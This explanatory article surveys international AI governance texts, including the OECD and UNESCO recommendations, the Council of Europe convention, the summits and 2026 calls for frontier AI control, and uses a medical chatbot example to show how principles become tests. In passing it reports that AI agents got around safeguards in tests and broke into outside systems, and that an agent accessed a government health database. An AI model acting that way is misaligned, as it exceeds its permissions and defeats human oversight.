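# Shared international principles for judging whether an AI system's behaviour is beneficial or harmful

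## What a shared standard for judging AI would have to contain

Shared international principles for artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments, companies or other organisations from several countries jointly set out what AI should and should not do. Most are short and general, with principles such as that AI should be safe and fair and should benefit people. A standard for judging AI has to be specific enough for people in different countries to use it and reach the same answer about whether a particular system's behaviour, such as a chatbot telling a user to ignore a chest pain, was beneficial, acceptable or harmful. Few of the texts that governments have signed so far are that specific.

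Many organisations began to publish AI principles around 2016. Roger Clarke lists the British Standards Institute and the European Parliament among the first, and by 2019 he had merged 30 sets into a list of 50 principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies and government agencies issued the most. An early and influential example is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. That January, the institute brought more than a hundred researchers and other thinkers to a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles. Five concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern much more capable future machines. The list has since gathered 5,720 signatures. Governments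 followed with the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

### Behaviour, conduct and effects

The Asilomar list mixes different kinds of principles, which a judge has to assess separately. The principle that "AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" is about how a system behaves. The principle that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety is about how people behave. A third, that all of humanity should share in the prosperity AI creates, is about effects on society, which no single system or company brings about alone. A verdict on one of these does not settle the others. A chatbot may behave well even though its maker tested it carelessly,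 and a thousand chatbots that each behave acceptably may together put a profession out of work.

Anyone judging an AI system's behaviour also needs to know what counts as an AI system. The OECD's members revised their definition in November 2023. Under the current definition, an AI system runs on a machine, has "explicit or implicit objectives", and infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These outputs can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Systems can differ in their autonomy and their "adaptiveness after deployment". The definition is deliberately broad and covers music recommenders, chatbots, and older systems that reason from rules and facts supplied by human experts.

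Two parts of the definition matter for judging AI. The first is "implicit objectives". The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that when developers train a model to imitate human language, it may take on objectives from the data without the engineers knowing. An assessor therefore has to look at what a system does and cannot rely on its stated purpose. The second is adaptiveness. If a system goes on learning after release, later changes may invalidate its developers' original assurances, so a verdict applies only to the version the assessor examined. The definition does not cover liability, and the OECD's explanation leaves responsibility for harmful effects with humans. The OECD calls the people and organisations with an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it, "AI actors". Its wider term, "stakeholders", also covers anyone the system affects.

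### The four layers

A standard that leads from a general statement to a judgement on a particular case has four layers. A principle is the general statement, such as "AI systems should be safe". A criterion is a more specific condition that a system must satisfy to meet the principle. A decision test is a procedure that turns a description of what the system did into the fourth layer, a verdict, usually with an indicator (something measurable) and a pass mark (the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable). A standard for drinking water has the same layers. "Water should be safe to drink" is a principle, "it should not contain a dangerous amount of lead" is a criterion, comparing a laboratory measurement with a legal limit is a decision test, and "this tap is unfit for use" is a verdict.

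People can agree on the first layer, the principles, and still disagree on the rest. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, more than any other principle, yet the documents differed widely over what developers should disclose. Some listed source code, others the use of data or the limitations of the system. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives a reason to expect this. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several rival meanings that people can hold sincerely and rationally, and the disagreement stays hidden until someone has to apply the word. Turning a principle into norms, and the norms into requirements, takes a new value judgement at each stage. So, on Mittelstadt's account, wide support for a principle does not justify the particular requirement that someone later derives from it.

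*Ethics as a service* (2021) defends general principles against the complaint that they lack detail by comparing them to a constitution, which leaves the detail to legislation. The comparison is fair, but a constitution has a legislature to write the statutes and courts to apply them. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies play a similar role by settling hard cases, and clinicians seldom reason directly from high-level principles. In 2019, Mittelstadt found no proven equivalent in AI development. The defence therefore works only if someone builds institutions that can turn general AI principles into detailed rules and apply them.

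### A chatbot where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.9, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Suppose a woman there, hours from the nearest clinic, has a sudden violent headache and asks a chatbot what to do. Officials from two countries have to judge the chatbot, and both accept the principle that it should be safe and benefit her.

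The two officials disagree about the criterion. One wants the advice to be as good as a competent doctor's, while the other wants it to be better than the help the patient could otherwise get, which may come from a neighbour or a health worker with brief training. The same chatbot can fail the first criterion and meet the second. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) reports that researchers collected more than 5,000 real questions from community health workers in Rwanda, and that AI tools generally gave better answers than local clinicians did. That is encouraging on the second official's criterion, but it does not settle what happens when a patient asks the questions herself.

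Suppose they compromise and agree that the user should come away knowing what may be wrong and what to do about it. They still need a test, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows that the results can differ greatly depending on whether they test the model alone or people using it. The researchers gave ten medical scenarios to three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Then 1,298 adults in the UK worked through the scenarios, some with one of these models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%, no better than participants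 without one. Users often left out symptoms or did not take up a correct suggestion. In an extreme case, two people described a bleed around the brain to the model in very similar words, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

If the pass mark for naming a relevant condition were, say, 80%, the official who tests the model would approve it and the official who tests people using it would not. The models are old and the British participants had other sources, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do for the woman with the headache, but what matters for a standard is the gap between the two procedures' results.

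In 2026 a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients of a Boston clinic before their appointments, and its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand, although in up to six conversations they put something right or added information. Without a control group, the study can help show whether the chatbot meets the criterion "does nothing dangerous under supervision", but not whether it "leaves patients better off than they would have been".

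Even a shared test may not settle whether an AI system is beneficial. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that advised them, rather than their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI, but the margin of error included no effect. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the system, the officers who had it wrote better notes, and it cost about four US cents per patient. Two officials could accept all these findings and still disagree, with one calling the system beneficial and the other calling it merely acceptable.

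### Why a worldwide standard, and why not

One argument for sharing the four layers, rather than having each country build its own, is that one model serves many countries at once. In one of the British conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. If a regulator in Nairobi discovers a fault in a model, users in Lima are probably exposed to it already, and a warning is more useful if both countries' regulators describe and test the behaviour in the same way. If countries' rules conflict, developers must build separate versions, follow the strictest rule everywhere or stay out of some markets. OECD staff made a related point about definitions in a post that The Living Library reprinted, writing that governments' laws can work together across borders if they all adopt the same one.

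One argument against a worldwide standard is that it may fix ideas in place before anyone knows whether they are right. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system about four and a half years after adopting it, and revised its AI principles about six months later. In medicine, the American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to do patients good, and respect for patients' own choices gained ground only later, as Mittelstadt recounts. If every country had bound itself to the 1847 view, that correction would arguably have come more slowly, because no country could have watched another try something else.

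A common standard also takes choices away from national governments. For example, how much risk a country accepts from unsupervised AI medical advice reasonably depends on how many doctors it has. There is a precedent for handling this problem in trade law. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade is meant to stop members from using product rules as disguised protectionism while leaving them free to regulate for legitimate public purposes.

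It also matters who writes the standard. The places where people have most reason to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor had little part in the early drafting. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. None of the OECD's members is African. However, a count of documents is a crude measure of influence, and countries without a text of their own may have had a voice through international organisations.

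These objections apply more strongly to some layers than to others. Countries that describe behaviour in the same terms and run the same tests give up little freedom, and their regulators can compare findings even without a common pass mark. Agreeing on a pass mark would restrict them more. But the choice of test is also political, as the two officials discovered, so a country cannot treat it as a purely technical decision.

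### Kinds of international instrument

How binding a standard is depends on the kind of text that contains it. A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that creates legal rights and duties under international law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an agreement called a "convention", a "protocol" or even a "declaration" can be a treaty if the parties intended to bind themselves.

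An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. It expresses a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that accept it, called "adherents", to do their best to carry it out. Countries outside the OECD can adhere too. The OECD can also adopt decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain, but it used a recommendation for AI.

Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal aspirations rather than binding obligations. Ten countries and the European Union signed one on AI in Seoul in May 2024, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). As exceptions, the United Nations guide cites the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding at first but whose provisions may have become so through custom.

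A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to make, measure or test something. Trade law treats standards as voluntary and regulations as mandatory, but a regulator can make a standard mandatory by writing it into a rule. Of all these instruments, a technical standard is the best suited to setting out criteria and tests, because treaties and declarations tend to state only principles.

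A company pledge creates no duties between states. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, made such a pledge at the Seoul summit. Others joined later. Leading developers that had not already done so were to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, which left each company to write its own criteria and test.

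## Choosing a forum and winning signatures

Governments have sought agreement on AI in standing organisations such as the OECD, at the United Nations, through a treaty, and at a series of summits with no permanent staff. Much depends on the choice, because a forum's membership rules determine who can sign and its customs determine what a signature commits them to. Both are usually settled before drafting begins.

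| Forum and text | Who takes part | Legal status | Follow-up | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | 38 members, plus non-members that adhere | Non-binding | Periodic report to the OECD Council; online database of national policies | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 |
| G20 AI Principles | Large economies, including the US, China, India and Russia | Non-binding | None of their own | June 2019 |
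| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 member states at adoption | Non-binding | National reports every four years; readiness assessments | November 2021 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | 21 signatories, including the EU, the US and the UK | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Conference of the Parties; national reports | Opened September 2024; not in force by October 2026 |
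| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments, a wider group of supporting countries, companies that volunteer | Non-binding | Company reports, which the OECD publishes | Code of conduct October 2023; reporting from February 2025 |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | All UN members | Non-binding | No dedicated machinery | March and July 2024 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Delegations from 163 countries, more than 1,000 organisations | A discussion with a co-chairs' summary | Second session in New York, May 2027 | July 2026 |
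| AI summits, Bletchley to New Delhi | Depends on the host's invitations | Non-binding declarations; company pledges | Left largely to the next host | November 2023 to February 2026 |

### What happens after a government signs

According to the OECD, its digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times over the following winter, and ministers adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. As G20 members, China and Russia thus gave political support to a text that mostly wealthy democracies had written, though neither took on a legal duty by doing so.

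Checking how governments use the Recommendation is slower. The committee first reported on this in 2024 and concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation but that parts of it needed updating. The next report is due by May 2029, within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones at least every ten years. In the meantime, governments can list their AI policies in a public database that the OECD opened in 2020.

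UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reached many more countries when all 193 of its member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The United States was not among them because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 but has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO also offers governments a readiness assessment, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, which dozens of countries have taken up. The assessment may show a ministry that it has no regulator able to inspect an AI system, but it does not include inspecting any systems.

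The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023, deals with companies more directly. It produced a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, and since February 2025 developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks. Twenty organisations answered them in the first round. Taking part is voluntary, and no outside body audits the answers. The Norwegian government's speech *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* acknowledged that differing national requirements burden global platforms, but cited AI-enabled fraud, including record losses in Japan in 2025, as a problem Norway could not handle alone.

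The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the second, on helping poorer countries build capacity. Neither covers military uses. A UN timeline describes the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both from September 2024, as providing the mandate for a model of AI governance. The UN has since set up a scientific panel, which warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and a Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

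More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. They repeatedly raised unequal access to AI, the protection of children and human rights, and developing countries' ability to shape AI as well as use it. The two chairs then summarised the discussion and the points on which views seemed to be converging. It was easy to gather 163 delegations because no government had to sign the summary, but for the same reason it is hard to hold any of them to it.

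All of these mechanisms review countries or companies, so none would give an official a verdict on the chatbot that advised the woman with the headache. Even the "internationally comparable indicators" that the OECD encourages governments to develop are meant to measure AI research, development and deployment, and progress in carrying out the principles, not whether a given system behaved well.

### A treaty with one ratification

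The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, chose the strongest kind of text, a legally binding treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first such international treaty on the subject. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 on 23 October. China is not among them. Fifteen are members of the organisation, and the other six are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the European Union.

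Signing a treaty of this kind does not bind a government. The government must also ratify it, which often requires its parliament's approval. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. More than two years after the first ten signatories signed it, the convention binds nobody because only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

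The drafters also made part of the treaty optional. Each party must address the risks that private companies' AI creates, but it may do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures, while Norway and the European Union chose to apply the obligations. The Union added that it would meet these obligations through its existing AI Act, so the treaty may change little for companies that already sell AI systems in Europe.

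### Whether wider membership costs content

People who negotiate international texts often assume that each new signature requires cutting some content, because the most reluctant signatory decides what stays in. The AI summits seem like a fair test of this, since successive hosts invited many of the same governments but ended up with different sets of signatories.

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced a declaration signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. It was mostly an agreed description of the risks and a promise to keep talking. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China and India, accepted a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. In New Delhi a year later, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed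 a declaration that contained no concrete commitments.

An undemanding text does not guarantee signatures. The United States signed in New Delhi, where the text required nothing, but it and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, which was hardly demanding either. The Paris statement set out priorities, such as making AI accessible and sustainable, with no duties or deadlines. The British government said it refused because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. Britain wanted more in the text and the United States apparently wanted less, so it is hard to think of an amendment that would have persuaded both to sign.

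A change of government probably explains more of the American absence than the wording does. The United States signed at Bletchley in 2023 and signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature in 2024, both under President Biden. The Paris summit took place three weeks into President Trump's second term. Canada and Japan signed the convention, a binding treaty, on 11 February 2025, the second day of that summit, in the same week that other governments did not sign the summit's non-binding statement.

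UNESCO's Recommendation shows that a text can be both widely adopted and specific. It has one of the longest lists of adopting governments of any AI text, China's included, and it states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is more specific than anything in the OECD principles. However, no body can act on a breach. A very wide forum can apparently accept specific words so long as governments face no consequences for ignoring them. The Council of Europe's difficulty in collecting ratifications supports this, since governments were willing to sign its binding text but most have so far put off ratifying it.

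### The call that Finland and Norway led

In September 2026 a smaller group asked for more in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The call followed a summer in which AI agents had got around safeguards in tests and broken into outside systems. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

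Reports give different totals for who endorsed it. The official Finnish announcement of 21 September, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gave the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list published the same day matches these figures. It has two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call remained open to other leaders.

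The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil are not on the list of 21 September, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that France is also absent. Five of the G20's 19 member countries signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Signatories outside Europe also include Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Two African presidents signed, although African governments had seldom helped to launch texts of this kind.

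The call proposes more than the New Delhi declaration, but others would have to do most of it. The companies that would have to submit to testing are largely American and Chinese. Only a government can make a test mandatory, and the text does not commit any signatory to passing such a law. UN members are to "explore" the proposed institution, and the thresholds at which it would convene them are not yet defined. So the 20 countries gave up less than a first reading suggests, which may help explain why they agreed so fast.

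France responded on 9 November, when President Macron hosted a meeting at which six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had been on the September list. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

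These signatories commit themselves to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that others can compare them, and to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols and results. This comes closer to a shared decision test than any of the earlier declarations, but it doesn't define what counts as passing. Stanciuc noted that there are no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. Companies are to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and two authorities could recognise different ones.

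Published copies of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ. The Élysée's copy lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as matters needing urgent results, while the Canadian copy omits verification. The difference matters because it leaves unclear whether the signatories have promised to work on verification. A treaty has an official keeper who holds the authentic text and records each signature with its date, but a declaration that several governments post on their own websites has no such keeper unless the signatories appoint one.

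The number of governments fell from dozens in New Delhi to 20 for the September call and six for the Paris Call, and the commitments became more definite each time. This only loosely supports the assumption about membership and content, because the three texts deal with partly different subjects and the summer's agent incidents gave the two later groups a reason to act that the delegates in New Delhi did not have.

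### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States has endorsed declarations about AI while opposing institutions to carry them out. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He repeated the point on 23 September 2026 at the UN Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, which France convened. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

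One argument for this position is that the United States is home to most of the leading developers, so a global regulator would restrict it more than anyone else. It would also have to share control of that regulator with governments it regards as rivals. The worry about imposing a mistaken standard everywhere also applies. But users elsewhere bear some of the risk. On the day of the Council meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia cannot regulate how an American company tests its models in the United States, so without an international arrangement it depends on American rules and the company's own care.

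China took the opposite position at the Council. It has proposed global arrangements since 2023, when it published a Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. Such a body could give countries without large AI developers a say in decisions and help with training and equipment. It would also give China influence over the agenda. Governments can more easily support creating a body than agree on what it may demand, and China has not said that foreign inspectors could test its developers' models.

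The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Center on International Cooperation calls the incident deal narrow. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

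Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Until the two governments publish a common text, nobody else can tell how much of this account both would accept. Still, China's phrase about human control is very close to the September call, whose signatories write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". China did not sign the call but publicly supported its central sentence.

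### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

Britain did not sign in Paris in 2025, and it is not on the September list or the Paris Call's list. It plans to work through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported this plan on the day of the Paris Call. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

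So far, only the government that proposed the Manchester Compact has committed to it. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact adopted by all its members would have the two signatures that the September call lacks. But because the G20 works by consensus, either country could strike out any line it disliked. Disclosure of incidents may be the easiest part to agree on, since the two governments have already discussed a channel for it. Independent checks will be harder if the American government regards them as a step towards global governance. Burnham could instead offer the compact to whichever members are willing, but it would then look much like the Paris Call.

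The plan could also delay AI legislation in Britain. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked in September for one. If the G20 takes two years to agree on general principles, Britain could spend those two years without the national rules that would put them into practice.

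The Dumfries House Principles began with a different convener, King Charles, who invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks afterwards. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published on 4 December, describes principles that treat AI as an engine of human progress. Under these principles, AI should serve people and the environment, developers should be prudent at the frontier, and humans should remain accountable. AI should also create opportunities in work and education, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.

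The foundation presents the Principles as values and limits against which people might judge their own choices about AI, and acknowledges that they do not prescribe a system of regulation. Judging those choices is quite different from testing what an AI system did. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Principles and said engineers would have to put them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

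People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the Principles. Contributing commits a company to less than signing would, and a company that later ignored the Principles would break no promise to any government. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon were also not among the companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November. As with governments, more companies seem willing to support general values than to promise comparable test results. This is weak evidence, because both lists are short and the companies may have had other reasons for their choices.

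### What speaks for each forum

The OECD has the best record of writing definitions and criteria. It has a standing committee, a network of experts, and a text it has revised twice as the technology changed. Its weakness is that non-members who adhere to the text are accepting something others drafted.

The United Nations and UNESCO can answer that objection. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's opening debate in 2026, up from five in 2022, and many of the governments that raised it have no leading developer and no place in the G7 or the G20. A universal forum is the natural place to find out whether a proposed test makes sense in a country with few doctors or poor internet connections, but it would struggle to settle technical details quickly because its 193 governments have different agendas.

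A treaty makes sense where the main fear is that a later government will change its mind. American policy since 2024 shows that this fear is justified, and that signing a treaty without ratifying it does not prevent such a reversal. The Council of Europe's convention could still be useful if it receives four more ratifications, because its parties would then have to report to one another on what they had done. A treaty is too slow for a detailed test that needs revision every few months.

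An advantage of the Hiroshima process is that companies, which hold most of the information about how their models behave, already answer its questions. If the G7 added questions about specific test results and let outsiders check the answers, it would have something close to a shared set of indicators without a new institution. The summits bring together heads of government and heads of companies, and have obtained company pledges that a purely diplomatic meeting probably would not have. But each host chooses the guests and the theme, which has moved from safety at Bletchley to impact in New Delhi.

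Talks between the United States and China leave out most of the world, and outsiders cannot yet verify their results. But they are the only channel devoted to the two countries with the leading developers. When an incident might be mistaken for an attack, a working line of communication between the two governments could matter more than a declaration signed by a hundred countries.

A coalition such as the one behind the Paris Call can start before reluctant countries agree. If its members publish evaluations in a standard format, regulators in countries that never signed can use them. Other countries could adopt the method later without joining the coalition, much as the G20 took up principles from the OECD within a month in 2019. The G20 might do the same in 2027 with a method for evaluating frontier models, provided the United States is willing to see it as a way of measuring AI rather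 than governing it.

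## Writing a text that everyone can sign

Once governments have chosen a forum, they need wording they can all accept. The OECD and UNESCO texts are among the most widely adopted. The OECD's five principles are short and use many qualifying words, such as "unreasonable" and "appropriate". UNESCO's text is longer and stricter in places, but it leaves many difficult decisions to whoever applies it.

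### The five OECD principles

| Principle | Whom or what it addresses | Words that leave the verdict open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders | "beneficial outcomes" |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI actors | "appropriate to the context" |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | "meaningful information"; "where feasible and useful" |
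| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | AI systems, then "mechanisms" that somebody should put in place | "unreasonable" risks; "undue harm"; "as appropriate" |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | "based on their roles"; "consistent with the state of the art" |

Four of the five OECD principles describe what people and organisations should do. Only the safety principle opens with how AI systems themselves should behave, so an official judging a system's behaviour can use only part of the text directly.

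Under principle 1.1, stakeholders should pursue "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", such as greater creativity, less inequality and protected natural environments. A translation tool might bring foreign books to millions of readers but halve translators' incomes, and the principle offers no way to decide whether that outcome is beneficial. If the outcome is bad, it is also hard to say who has failed, since stakeholders include everyone a system affects.

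Under principle 1.2, AI actors should respect a long list of values, including dignity, autonomy, privacy, fairness and labour rights. They should also set up safeguards, such as human oversight, that suit the context and match the state of the art. Tying a requirement to the state of the art lets it rise as technology improves, without anyone having to amend the text. But an assessor then has to find out what careful developers are currently doing before faulting anyone.

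The transparency principle is more specific. AI actors should tell people about a system's capabilities and limitations, let them know when they are dealing with AI, and give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. They have to explain the data and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The duty to reveal that a system is AI has no such exception of its own, so an official could fairly confidently fault a company whose chatbot posed as a human nurse.

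Under the accountability principle, AI actors should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can analyse a system's outputs, and should manage risks throughout the system's life. An auditor could check most of this in a company's files without seeing how the system treated any user.

The safety principle bears most directly on the woman with the headache. Under it, AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks. The reference to foreseeable use helps the two officials. Users foreseeably leave out symptoms, so testing the model alone on complete descriptions covers too little. But "unreasonable" does not settle the officials' original disagreement about whether to compare the chatbot's risks with a doctor's or a neighbour's.

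### What the 2024 revision added

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Under the new wording, safeguards should also address intentional or unintentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. A developer would therefore struggle to dismiss a complaint about the headache advice by saying it had sold the chatbot as a writing assistant.

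Under another addition, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm" or exhibits "undesired behaviour". "Undue" implies that some harm is acceptable, but the clause doesn't specify how much. "Undesired behaviour" has no threshold, and the clause doesn't specify who must find the behaviour undesirable. The term could cover a hospital's model that invents dosages, but also a model that describes officials' corruption, if their government is the one objecting. The clause also covers only the ability to intervene, so a company could comply by building an off switch and never using it.

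The revision also dealt with information integrity, stating that AI actors should address false information that AI amplifies, whether people spread it by mistake or on purpose, while respecting freedom of expression. Governments can accept this wording even if they disagree about which statements are false or what the authorities may do to stop them.

Other changes clarified what AI actors should disclose, moved traceability and risk management under accountability, and added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The principles now cover more subjects than in 2019, but anyone applying them still has to decide what counts as meeting them.

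### UNESCO's wider list and firmer prohibitions

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its members adopted in 2021, sets out four values and ten principles. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The principles are meant to make these values concrete enough for policy. Several have close OECD counterparts, including those on safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Others, such as public awareness and literacy, are not separate principles in the OECD's list.

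The principle called "Proportionality and Do No Harm" is the most useful for judging a system. Under it, nobody should use AI beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim, and where harm is possible, there should be procedures to assess the risk and measures to prevent it. The decision to use AI and the choice of method must also meet three conditions. The method should suit the aim and be proportionate to it, it should not violate human rights, and it should suit the context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". These conditions are closer to criteria than most of the OECD's wording. For example, if an employer bought a system marketed as able to detect dishonesty from applicants' faces, an official could object to the science without working out how much harm the system had done.

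UNESCO's ban on social scoring and mass surveillance is part of the same principle. Social scoring generally means rating people on their conduct and treating them better or worse as a result. An official applying this kind of ban only has to decide whether a use falls under it, not weigh harms against benefits. But the paragraph defines neither term, so a government that installs face-recognition cameras in every railway station could call them crime prevention, while its neighbour calls them mass surveillance.

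UNESCO also goes further than the OECD on explanations. It says users should receive a meaningful explanation with any decision if the AI application affects them in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. An assessor can check whether a user received one, whereas the OECD's wording, "where feasible and useful", largely leaves the matter to the developer.

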